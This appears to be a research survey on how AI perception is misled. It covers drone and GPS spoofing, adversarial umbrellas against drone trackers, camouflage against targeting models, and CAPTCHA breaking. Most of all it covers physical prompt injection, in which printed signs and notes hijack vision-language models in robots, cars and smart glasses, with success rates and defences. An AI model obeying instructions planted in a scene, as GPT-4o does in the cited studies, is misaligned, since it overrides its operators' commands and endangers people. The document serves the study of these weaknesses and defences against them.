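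NHTSA describes none of the nine FSD crashes as the result of a deliberate attack. The attacks on moving vehicles by Sato, Wang and their colleagues were all experiments on private roads or an empty parking deck. The crash record is only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack in traffic, because investigators looking into glare and dust might not recognise a false sensor reading. The crashes do show that common road conditions can make a camera-based system fail without an attack.

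## Drones: tests and the record from the field

A small drone usually gets its position from satellite navigation such as GPS. It keeps its balance with gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning. Popular Science's *Korean Researchers Knock Drones Out Of The Air With Sound* explains that gyroscopes let a drone correct for wind. That correction needs no AI. To follow a person or a vehicle, the drone uses a camera and an AI model that finds the target in each picture. Feeding false signals to the satellite receiver or the gyroscopes is sensor spoofing, while deception through the camera usually means making the model misread an accurate picture. Researchers have done both in tests, and the war in Ukraine provides a record, though a poor one, of what happens when armies try.

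### False positions and disturbed gyroscopes

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin led the first public demonstration of GPS spoofing against a drone in June 2012. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that false signals made the drone's receiver register a climb, and the drone flew sharply downward. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that in 2013 the team sent a 213-foot yacht hundreds of yards off course without setting off an alarm.

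Iran claimed in late 2011 to have captured an American military drone by spoofing. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) treats that claim as unproven. The university's tests do not confirm it, because they used civil GPS signals and its own drone.

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reported that sound disturbed 7 of 15 types of gyroscope and crashed one of two target drones in all 20 trials. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists remedies, most of which require changes to the hardware. As with other sensor spoofing, a larger AI model would not remove this weakness.

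### A drone that misjudges distance

The most detailed study of camera-guided drones is *FlyTrap*, which Xie, Fakih and colleagues from the University of California, Irvine, presented in February 2026. It showed that a person being followed by a drone could draw it closer by opening a patterned umbrella.

Such drones commonly judge distance by apparent size. A tracking model draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forward or back to keep the box as large as it was at the start. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance. If the model draws the box at only a fraction $s$ of its correct height, a drone that should stay at distance $d_0$ will therefore settle at

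$$d = s\,d_0$$

If the box is half as tall as it should be, a drone that should stay 12 metres away stops at 6. The umbrella caused this kind of error, though a human observer would see someone standing still and holding it.

The researchers tested a basic and a refined version of the attack on four trackers whose internals they knew. They also tried an umbrella with just a photograph of the person on it.

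| Tracker | Photograph, on video | Refined attack, on video | Basic attack, within 0.5 m | Refined attack, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 50.8% | 0% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 49.1% | 0% | not tested |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 35.6% | 0% | not tested |

In the video tests, the attack succeeded on a frame if the tracker's confidence stayed above a threshold while its box lay inside the umbrella and covered less than a set share of it. The percentages are averages over many values of both thresholds. The attack worked best on MixFormer, which has the most modern design and needs the most computing. Four trackers are too few to show a trend, but the result gives no reason to think that better trackers are less vulnerable.

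The last two columns come from closed-loop tests, in which each error changes the drone's position and so what its camera sees next. For safety, a person carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving forward until the box regained its original size. The paper also reports 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, but this figure means little. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven were already that close.

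The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never hit anything. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker's output that the Mini 4 Pro has. Ten flights per drone give a rough estimate, since six crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

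Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it carried a basic version of the attack. Video tests of transfer between the four trackers help explain why. The basic attack scored 13.1% on average on trackers it was not prepared for, and the refined one only 4.0%. The refined version had perfect results in the hand-carried tests, but it is less likely to work on an unfamiliar drone. Xie and colleagues acknowledge as limitations this weak transfer and the fact that they do not know how the commercial systems work inside.

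They also tested three published defences on recorded video or in simulation:

- PercepGuard checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases under the original attack, but in only 2.8% after the researchers adapted the attack to it.
- VOGUES compares the tracker's answer with those of other models. It raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases under the adapted attack and in 66.3% when somebody opened an ordinary umbrella, so its alarms say little about whether an attack is under way.
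- VisionGuard looks for irregularities in the drone's own motion. It missed the attack at every setting, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking.

The adapted attacks relied on knowledge of both the tracker and the defence, and the team did not test them on commercial drones. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training designed for this kind of tracker, and they consider the one defence made specifically for it too slow for a drone in flight. A drone has to analyse many images a second on a small onboard computer, so gains in robustness that depend on very large models may take a long time to reach drones.

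The Irvine team informed DJI and HoverAir. The university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2026) quotes Xie as saying that the use of such drones in public or by the police should be reconsidered. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three small consumer models. A drone that measured distance directly, for instance with LiDAR, would have a second reading that conflicts with the shrunken box.

### Interference with satellite navigation

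Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both have become common far from any battlefield. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report in which six European countries counted nearly 123,000 affected flights between January and April 2025 and traced the interference to Russian sites. In April the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports suspected spoofing of more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. In July 2026 the European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), revised its safety bulletin to address increasingly severe and sophisticated interference.

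The effects of spoofing can outlast the false signal. Slides from a September workshop of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), cover 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 10% were still broadcasting positions with no assurance of accuracy when they reached oceanic airspace. According to the same slides, pilots report between 2.6% and 8.1% of incidents, so counts based on their reports alone would miss most of the interference.

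The evidence on military drones is more indirect. Two Ukrainian drones hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia on May 7, 2026. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls the minister's statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic. However, Ukraine had good reason to blame Russia, because its drones had just hit a friendly country.

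Estonia's defence minister was more cautious. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), the minister listed routing mistakes, technical faults and Russian interference as possible causes, and had no confirmed explanation for one drone that arrived in November via Lithuania and Latvia. Thousands of drones attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period, so most did not stray into the country. But Estonian radar detects low-flying objects only intermittently, so the true number of incursions may be higher than 39.

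### From satellites to cameras

Both armies have responded by making drones less dependent on radio signals. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, the drone compares them with images from its camera to work out its position and correct its course. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has described such a system on Russia's upgraded Geran-4 attack drone, where it works alongside satellite and inertial navigation. According to Katola's *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass* (2026), Russia has also begun to fit Geran drones with magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field and are not affected by GPS jamming.

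Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators fly its mid-range drones to a target area, where onboard AI takes over, recognises military equipment and steers the final dive (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). The military news site Trench Art says that AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on mid-range ones, and that it has largely solved the problem of jammed links to operators.

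An adviser to Ukraine's president, quoted by NV, says electronic warfare does not affect a drone that navigates by pictures of the terrain. If so, the switch to optical navigation did remove a weakness, but the drone now needs the ground to match its stored pictures. The title of UNN's *Нечувствительные к РЭБ, но зависящие от баз данных* (2026) describes such navigation as insensitive to electronic warfare but dependent on databases. Darkness is another limit. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a presidential adviser's warning in October that Ukraine might have to turn off road lighting if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. A human navigator would also struggle over a blacked-out landscape, so this is a limit of cameras and not a perceptual weakness in the strict sense.

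Target recognition adds the kinds of weaknesses found in other vision models, though these are probably narrower than satellite navigation's vulnerability to false signals. A false satellite signal can mislead many different receivers at once, including those in airliners, whereas an input that misleads one vision model may have no effect on another, as was the case with most of the Irvine umbrellas. Errors may have worse consequences, however, because the model now helps choose what to hit. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian developers say they hesitate to remove people entirely because AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian in a similar uniform. A model that can read might also obey written commands, a risk that satellite navigation never posed.

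### Tyres, stripes and painted outlines

Simple deceptions are still in use, and some now seem to be aimed at machines. In 2023 pictures appeared of Russian bombers with tyres on their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to attract missiles to empty concrete, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

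In late May 2026, Russian trucks began to appear with black-and-white stripes while Ukraine was attacking supply roads with AI-assisted drones. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint could work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the pictures the drones' models learned from. Humphreys expected any one design to have a "brief shelf life", since Ukraine could retrain its models on painted trucks and Russia could then change the paint. Trucks with a swirling design soon appeared.

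Other experts doubted that the stripes would help much. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report, quotes the researcher Branka Marijan, who pointed out that paint does little against a thermal camera. Marijan also warned that a model retrained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Even a Russian military blogger thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms.

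Laboratory results suggest that retraining would still help after some changes of paint, but not indefinitely. Zimmerli and colleagues' retrained classifier worked on overlays with new shapes but not new colours. The American think tank CSIS similarly notes in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage but needs continuous updates with real-world data.

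The paint's effect also depends on how much the drone does without an operator. The American-made Hornet drone reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which AI may have flagged, and then dives at it without further help. A person can easily recognise a striped truck, so the stripes protect it only if the model fails to flag it or loses track of it during the dive. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes.

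### What can be known from a war

Neither army has published how often its drones hit painted and unpainted trucks. If the stripes work, Russia gains by keeping quiet and Ukraine by denying it. A Ukrainian drone commander said in June that the paint would "not prevent us in any way" from burning vehicles, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports. The commander would have had reason to say so whether or not the stripes work. Brave1 declined to discuss specifics.

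Photographs and wreckage are more reliable, but they can establish only that Russia painted its trucks or fitted a drone with a camera, not that either measure worked. A video of a burning striped truck may show a strike that a person guided to the end, and strike videos leave out the trucks that drones failed to detect. Ukraine's claim that its drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat is plausible, but the ministry gave no error rate. Measuring the paint's effect would require comparing attacks by the same type of drone on painted and unpainted trucks, including failed attacks and those in which the drone never found a target.

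## Text in a scene taken as an instruction

Being misled by written signs is the clearest candidate for a weakness that models gain as they become more capable, because only a model that can read can be misled this way. Unlike invisible changes to pixels, the text is visible to people, and it rarely fools them.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI found that the company's image-and-text model CLIP classified an apple as an iPod, with near certainty, when they attached a paper label with the word "iPod" to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) linked such errors to units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One unit, for example, responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* explains that the method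 exploits CLIP's ability to read and needs only pen and paper.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah pointed out that CLIP had to complete a caption from a fixed list of names, none of which described an apple with a label on it. Shah later reported that better-worded captions greatly reduced the error. The newsletter also describes an experiment in which Stanislav Fort added the correct written label to every CIFAR-10 test picture, raising CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Text in a picture is often good evidence of what the picture shows, so relying on it can help a model that learns from captioned photographs.

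### Misleading labels and model size

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 objects, each beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word, and made a copy of each picture with the word covered. Across 99 models that match pictures to text, as CLIP does, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference, but one network design scored from 68% to 92% depending on its training data. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, also describes CLIP's sensitivity to written words as built into its encoder at every size.

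Size did seem to help in image-and-language models, which had to choose between the object and the written word:

| Model | Accuracy with word covered | Accuracy with word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
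| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, so the largest one's advantage probably comes from its language model. A better language model seems to help little against the attacks on pixels. It probably helps more here because the encoder passes on information about both the object and the word, and the language model can use both. Performance does not rise steadily with size, however. The middle-sized models did no better than the smallest, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.0%.

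### Signs that change what a machine does

Unlike a false label, which can only change what a model calls an object, a false instruction can change what a machine does. In *CHAI*, Luis Burbano and colleagues tested misleading signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for pictures the researchers had not used to prepare the signs.

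| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a particular car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small robotic vehicle, two versions of the test | 4.3% | 87.8%, 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3%, 42.1% |

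GPT-4o made far fewer errors than InternVL without a sign, but signs misled it more often. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish reading ability as the cause.

The signs also worked better than those from SceneTAP, an earlier method that prepares a separate attack for each picture. On the pictures used to prepare them, the signs raised the success rate against GPT-4o from SceneTAP's 6.3% to 72.8% for landing, from 55.7% to 81.8% for driving and from 77.0% to 92.0% for aerial tracking. In simulated flights, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs; without a sign, it always chose the safe one.

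None of these tests used a commercial vehicle. The drones flew only in simulation, and the driving test used photographs from a public dataset. The robotic vehicle was a small research car that drove in the corridors of a university building, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. Its results have margins of error of up to 18 points. Both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving. The attacker knew the machine's task and could test signs on the model beforehand. A commercial car may not let an image-and-language model make such decisions, or may check them against other sensors.

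### Reading a note and obeying it

A written instruction works only if the model takes notice of it and then obeys:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{notices})$$

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, estimated both factors. They gave three models photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and baskets, and asked each to plan a robot arm's next move. A printed note on the table conflicted with the operator's command or was meant to replace it. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note, which never caused the errors in question.

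| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the note in its reasoning | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeyed, when it mentioned the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Obeyed, out of all trials | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen differed from the other models mainly in that it usually refused to follow the note, though it also mentioned the note less often. Most of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini used notes that posed as official instructions, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. More detailed commands from the operator did not protect the robot, and attacks succeeded most often when the commands were most detailed.

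The first row only roughly measures how often the models noticed a note. The researchers searched for keywords in the model's brief explanation, and a model can read a note without mentioning it. If that happened often, the models noticed more notes than the table shows and followed a smaller share of those they noticed.

The formula also shows why studies of scale could disagree. Suppose a small model notices 10% of signs and obeys 90% of those, so signs work 9% of the time. A medium model notices 80% and obeys 70% of those, which gives 56%. A large model notices every sign but obeys only 5%. Susceptibility then rises with ability at first and falls later. Two older studies each fit half of this pattern. *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) found that models that recognised characters poorly also tended not to follow instructions written in pictures,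 whereas *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that more powerful models were less distracted by misleading text.

### Whether larger models do worse

The best evidence that larger models do worse comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*. They put printed instructions in real rooms, took more than 200 photographs with smart glasses and tested 12 models on tasks such as giving directions and warning about stairs. The table averages their results over four distances.

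| Models compared | Smaller or older | Larger or newer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion parameters | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 and 235 billion | 25% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 33% |

In the first three rows, the larger model was at least about twice as susceptible. This might partly be because larger models read small text better, and the text was small in some photographs. The attack's success rate against the largest Qwen model fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. But size alone did not determine susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the signs only 8% of the time, and the newer Gemini model resisted them better than the older one.

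A study of a different task gives weaker support. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, added misleading text to pictures and asked models whether each picture was real or AI-generated. They tested versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and concluded that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. Part of their evidence is that one of the two larger versions had the highest attack success rate in seven of ten comparisons, but chance alone would produce that result in about two thirds of comparisons.

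On average across four kinds of misleading text, attacks on real photographs overturned 68% of the smallest version's correct answers and 90% of each larger version's. For AI-generated pictures, the rates were 59%, 54% and 57%, so size made little difference.

Letting a model reason before answering raised the attack success rate in 42 of 48 comparisons between the same model with and without reasoning. Lee and colleagues give examples in which the model used the misleading text as evidence for its verdict.

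Newer commercial models were vulnerable too. On one set of real photographs, the most effective text overturned 97% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 80% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 9% and 7% for random words. For AI-generated pictures, the highest rates on the same set were 40% and 58%. However, text that suggests a picture is AI-generated can be evidence that it is, and a person might believe it too.

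Spoken words can mislead models in a similar way. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added misleading speech to videos and reported an attack success rate of 61% on both a 7-billion and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rate was 48% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but 32% on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In these studies, the effect of size varies with the type of text. Using a larger language model usually helps a system resist a false label, but larger models have more often done worse against a written instruction. The exceptions among Claude and Gemini models suggest that a developer's training choices can matter more than size.

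### Defences

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on their robot task. The table shows how often the notes still worked.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Having the model check its plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

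None of the defences reduced the robot's performance on the sorting task, but that task required no reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the packet, and a car has to obey a stop sign. The *CHAI* team made the same objection in a 2026 conference talk and added that it is hard to determine which signs are legitimate.

A selective filter partly avoids this drawback. Li and colleagues used a separate language model to judge each piece of text in a photograph and blurred only what looked like a malicious instruction. On three tasks, this cut the attack's success rate against the largest Qwen, the most susceptible model, from 100% to between 12% and 15%. With the filter on, no model followed the signs more than 23% of the time on any task. *QuISE* (2026), which presents another defence, checks for this drawback by also testing models on ordinary questions that require reading, with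 500 examples from each collection.

These results are encouraging for defence against attackers who do not know about the defence being used. Neither the robot study nor the smart-glasses study tested attacks adapted to its defence, and such attacks defeated all thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. If a filter relies on a language model's judgement, an attacker can try to deceive that model too.

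### Misreading or misplaced obedience

One way to locate the error is to ask a model what the sign says and what else is in the scene. If both answers are right and the action is still wrong, the error is in how the model used the information. GPT-4o's explanation in the robotic vehicle test in *CHAI* fits this description. It reported the obstacle, quoted the sign correctly and stated that moving forward could cause a collision. GPT-4o then told the vehicle to proceed, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe. Similarly, in the robot-arm study, the model's reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks.

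A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but in these cases it at least shows that the model had read the text. The error was in treating the sign as having authority, which is not strictly a perceptual weakness.

It is harder to say whether errors caused by false labels are failures of perception or of instruction-following. A false label contains no instruction, but it changes the model's answer to a question about what is in the picture. In CLIP and related models, the word and the object affect the same internal units, so the error arises within perception. Shah's objection still applies in part, because the wording of the question can determine whether the model names the object or repeats the label.

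Better vision might also help a model judge whether text in a scene has authority. For example, the model might notice, as a person usually would, that a sheet of paper taped to a robot is not a traffic sign. But this helps only against crude imitations. If a forged sign looks exactly like a real one, the model can't detect the forgery from the picture, and people would probably obey the sign too.

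Better perception can therefore reduce errors caused by labels and crude forgeries, but it cannot by itself stop a model from obeying instructions it should ignore. It may even make this problem worse, since a model with sharper vision can read more signs from further away. The model would also have to learn whose instructions to follow and when an action is unsafe regardless of any sign. *CHAI* argues that a machine should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission. Authentication could help in a home, where the people allowed to give orders are known, but it is much less practical on a public street, where a stranger directing traffic may have good reason to hold up a sign.

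Developers can work on how a model judges whether text in a scene is an instruction separately from its vision. The weakness could therefore disappear from models that still misread altered pixels, or remain in models that perceive images perfectly.

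## Case histories: machine blind spots used as protection

Most of the weaknesses described so far put the machine's users at risk, but some people have relied on them for protection. Websites have used them to keep out automated programs, artists to stop image generators from copying their style, and individuals to avoid face recognition. These cases show how long such protection lasts once somebody has a reason to defeat it.

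### Distorted text

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Andrei Broder and colleagues invented the first one in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses to the search engine AltaVista. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted text.

Yahoo used a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described a program that read EZ-Gimpy's words correctly 92% of the time and solved 33% of a harder version. The program used a general method for recognising objects in cluttered pictures, not one specialised for CAPTCHAs. This pleased Manuel Blum, a pioneer of CAPTCHAs, who was quoted as "grateful" in *Up to the Challenge*, a news article about the result. Manber of Yahoo saw "more work to be done". In 2004, *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (Moy and colleagues) reported 99%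 accuracy on EZ-Gimpy.

Websites made the text harder to read, for people as well as for programs. Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, showed each of thousands of image CAPTCHAs to three people. All three gave the same answer 71% of the time on average, from 93% on one website's design to 35% on another's. If people rarely make the same mistake, 71% agreement means each person was right about 89% of the time. Real users may do better, since eBay's users passed 98.5% of about 14 million tests in one week of 2009.

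Distorted-text CAPTCHAs never stopped all abuse, because a spammer could pay people to read them. Bursztein and colleagues used a service that charged half a cent per CAPTCHA. The tests made abuse more expensive, and they worked as long as software could not solve them for less.

By the end of 2013, a neural network could read the distorted text used in CAPTCHAs. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network that Google researchers developed to read house numbers in street photographs. The paper also reports 99.8% accuracy on the hardest text puzzle of reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA service. A year later, Google announced in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) that distorted text alone was "no longer a dependable test".

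### Picture grids

The replacement asked visitors to pick all the pictures that matched a word, such as "cats" or, in later versions, "traffic lights". Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) report in *Robot Visions* that by 2016 researchers had a program that solved these tests with 70.78% accuracy.

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared them with the best published programs:

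| Test | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Software: accuracy | Software: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCaptcha picture grid | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

The human figures for text understate people's ability because they measure how often people agreed on an answer, with "a" and "A" counted as different. Ignoring case raises the figures to between 73% and 93%. The software figures come from separate studies with different test sets, so the four-point gap on reCAPTCHA's grids means little. Still, a test can't be used to distinguish programs from people if both pass it about equally often.

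Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their program, which used a fine-tuned version of a freely available vision model, got past reCAPTCHA 100% of the time. It needed 2.7 challenges on average, compared with 3.5 for the only person the team tested. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

The rise from about 70% to 100% may partly reflect a change in what researchers counted. The 2016 figure seems to describe single challenges, while the ETH team counted whether the program eventually got through. Its model classified single pictures correctly only 82.4% of the time. A website that lets people retry after a mistake must also let programs retry. A program that passes half its challenges and gets four tries will pass at least one 94% of the time.

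Sivakorn and Gottlieb's results from September 2026 show the same pattern. The free models they used, which had no training on CAPTCHAs and ran on an ordinary laptop, solved only 58% of one kind of grid and 43.5% of the other, but the complete program passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions.

Some newer CAPTCHAs are harder. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds, including sliding puzzles and icons that the visitor must click in order. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 35.4%. All four read distorted text perfectly, but none passed more than 55.5% of the icon tests. Success rates fell when the page was cluttered or when the test also checked how the agent had moved and clicked.

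These gaps may not last. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that targeted training raised one open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4 on the same tests. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents new puzzles that early-2026 agents mostly failed, but the agents often looked at the right part of the screen and then chose the wrong action. The puzzles therefore exploit poor action choices as well as poor perception.

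Even very capable models sometimes get stuck on CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes an account of a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricted access to it. Asked to find the shape that did not match the others, the model kept rechecking the same images and its own conclusions until the test expired. A single transcript cannot establish a failure rate, but a website's owner could not have predicted this failure from the model's general ability.

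### Signals other than perception

In 2013, before picture grids existed, Google developed a system that relied on more than perception. It judged visitors by their behaviour before, during and after the test. From December 2014, many visitors only had to tick a box, and Google showed a puzzle only if the system was unsure. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, never shows a puzzle and instead gives the website a risk score.

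The ETH team's results suggest that these signals strongly affect how many challenges a visitor faces. Their program faced 8.4 challenges on average when its browser had no history and 2.7 when the browser had a real user's history and cookies, although the program's vision was the same in both cases. A false history can therefore mislead the newer checks, so giving up on perception did not make the service secure.

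The burden on people gave providers a second reason to move on. A CAPTCHA has to let nearly everyone through, including people with poor eyesight or little patience, so designers cannot keep making it harder. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end, although they were paid. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 real users over 13 months, concluded that websites should retire reCAPTCHA's checkbox and picture tests.

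Many sites still fall back on a picture grid when the other signals are inconclusive. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this the weakest part of the system because it lets through programs that the behavioural check had already flagged as suspicious.

### Altered artworks

An image generator can learn an artist's style from a handful of pictures. Glaze, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes small changes to an artwork before the artist publishes it. People see nearly the same picture, but the generator's encoder represents it as a picture in another style. A generator trained on the altered pictures should learn the wrong style.

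Glaze's developers had artists judge imitations of protected and unprotected art. According to Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, the Glaze paper reported that imitation succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and failed in 4% with unprotected art. A judge comparing the two would prefer the imitation of protected art only if it had succeeded or the imitation of unprotected art had failed, so by these figures that could happen at most 10% of the time.

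Hönig and colleagues measured this preference directly for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained a generator on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists and asked crowd workers to compare its imitations with those of a generator trained on unprotected pictures. If workers preferred the first generator's imitations 0% of the time, protection would be complete, while a rate of 50% would mean no protection.

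For Glaze, the rate was 30% even when the researchers made no attempt to defeat it and only used different training software from the developers'. The best of four simple methods for removing the protection raised the median rate above 40% for all three tools. Most of these methods used software that already existed when the tools came out, so a forger could have defeated the tools from the start.

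The study has some weaknesses. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part, and crowd workers may miss differences that an artist would notice. Hönig and colleagues respond that people who buy art are often not artists either. A rate slightly above 40% also leaves a little protection, and some artists kept much more than others.

The Glaze developers had dismissed an earlier attack partly because it worked poorly on contemporary artists, whom the generator had not already learned to imitate. Hönig and colleagues' best method worked about equally well on contemporary and historical artists, with rates of 43.5% and 42.2%. Glaze 2.0, released after their user study, did not stop their methods either. The developers then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues accept protects against those specific methods. But it cannot help pictures somebody has already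 downloaded, and a forger may find a new method that works on the pictures it does protect.

### Altered faces

Fawkes applies the same idea to photographs of people. Users alter their pictures before posting them, so that a face recognition system trained on those pictures learns misleading features. The system should then fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, followed in January 2021.

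Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both on photographs of 530 celebrities. Against one older recognition model, the tools worked. The model failed to recognise protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected ones. Newer models were a different matter:

| Tool | Released | Where it worked | Where it failed |
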